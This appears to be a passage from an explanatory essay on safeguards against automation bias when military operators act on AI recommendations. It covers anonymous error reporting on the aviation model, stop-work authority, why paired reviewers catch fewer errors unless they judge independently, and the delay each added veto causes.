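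Challenge procedures designed for AI recommendations are at an early stage, and no American, NATO or allied force has published results from one. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, is developing software that criticises analysts' reports and suggests evidence they have missed. It could help an analyst who has accepted a chatbot's mistake, provided it does not rely on the same faulty source. A report by Britain's Alan Turing Institute recommended short, optional expert briefings before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI-enriched intelligence, but the most confident officials are the most likely to skip optional briefings. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions and an independent board to investigate every AI-related failure.

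### Reporting mistakes and stopping work

Civil aviation protects people who report their own errors. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier and reported it to their airline, but the warning did not reach TWA. The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting system soon afterwards and handed it to NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them.

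NASA removes names from the reports and looks for recurring hazards. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received around 100,000 reports a year, though nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

Armed forces could use such a system to learn about errors that did no harm. The duty officer at the airfield might report accepting a wrong classification that a colleague corrected seconds later. Trainers would learn more about everyday automation bias from a hundred such reports than from the few shootdowns on record. An independent body would have to hold the reports, because officers will not admit mistakes to the commander who writes their appraisals.

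Legal protection after a complaint is a weaker incentive. US law forbids reprisals against service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. But Congress's audit office found in 2015 that the Pentagon's reprisal investigations took 526 days on average, almost three times the limit, so an officer may miss a promotion before the investigation ends.

A report also comes too late to stop a bad decision, so some industries give workers the right to halt a job. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, everyone had that authority. Before the explosion that killed 11 workers in 2010, the crew saw abnormal results in a pressure test, accepted a mistaken explanation for them, and carried on. A survey on the rig weeks earlier found that 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. People who thought the well was safe had little reason to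 stop the job, and fear may have discouraged anyone who had doubts.

Pilots seldom use a similar right even where their airline promises not to blame them. Airlines tell pilots to break off a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a safe landing, which teaches pilots that continuing works. Going around has its own risks, so it is not the best choice in every unstable approach.

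This is discouraging for schemes that only permit operators to object. A commander can go further by asking operators who continued despite a clear warning sign to explain themselves, instead of asking those who stopped. At the airfield, an officer who fired after the tower reported a friendly jet on the same bearing would have to say what had ruled that jet out.

### Whether a second person catches more errors

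Working in pairs did not reduce automation errors among the students Skitka and colleagues studied, even though adding a second reviewer seems the simplest way to avoid relying on one person. In the companion NASA study of professional crews, a lesson about automation bias did not reduce errors, and neither did an on-screen prompt to verify.

Accident records also show that this safeguard can fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined 37 major airline accidents in which crew errors played a part, and found failures to monitor or challenge a colleague in 31. Those figures leave out every flight on which a second pilot caught a mistake, so they don't show that the safeguard is useless.

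The reason may be that each person relies on the other. The table shows the effect in an example with 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. In this example, either reviewer can veto a recommendation, and following wrong advice does nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Working alone, each reviewer catches 40% of errors and rejects 5% of right advice.

| Arrangement | Errors caught, out of 50 | Right advice rejected, out of 950 | Total cost |
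|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 48 | 318R |
| Two independent reviewers | 32 | 93 | 255R |
| Second reviewer usually trusts the first | 23 | 57 | 300R |
| Each relies on the other | 14 | 38 | 362R |

In the third row, the second reviewer catches only 10% of the errors the first missed and rejects 1% of the remaining correct advice. In the last row, the first reviewer has also relaxed, catching 20% of errors and rejecting 3% of correct advice. Although both reviewers sign, together they then do worse than one reviewer alone.

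Independence therefore matters more than the number of reviewers. The second person should not see the first person's decision and should ideally use separate evidence, so an officer at the radar and a controller in the tower make a better pair than two officers at the same screen.

### The cost of another veto

Each added reviewer can also block a sound decision. Jones describes a special operations headquarters in Baghdad where lawyers, air controllers and others each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorised a strike once every paddle was green, which sometimes took seconds. If five people each wrongly show red 3% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they block 14% of sound strikes. The paddles also make it easy for the last person to follow the rest. Having everyone reveal a colour at the same moment would keep their judgements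 independent and take no longer.

Reviewers who work at the same time cause less delay than a chain of approvals. Three two-minute checks take six minutes in sequence but only two in parallel. Parallel review is practical for a planned strike, but urgent targets leave less time for it. According to the Lieber Institute, urgent targets made up about 85% of targets in the campaign against Islamic State that began in 2014.

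A missile crew with one minute to decide cannot wait for a committee, but other people can object before the shift begins. They might challenge the software's definition of a missile, the decision to use automatic mode, or a plan to operate without a working link to the tower. If a reviewer had the power to keep the battery out of automatic mode until someone repaired the link, the review would take none of the crew's time during the attack. The commander would still have to weigh the danger of leaving the airfield with a slower defence during the repair.
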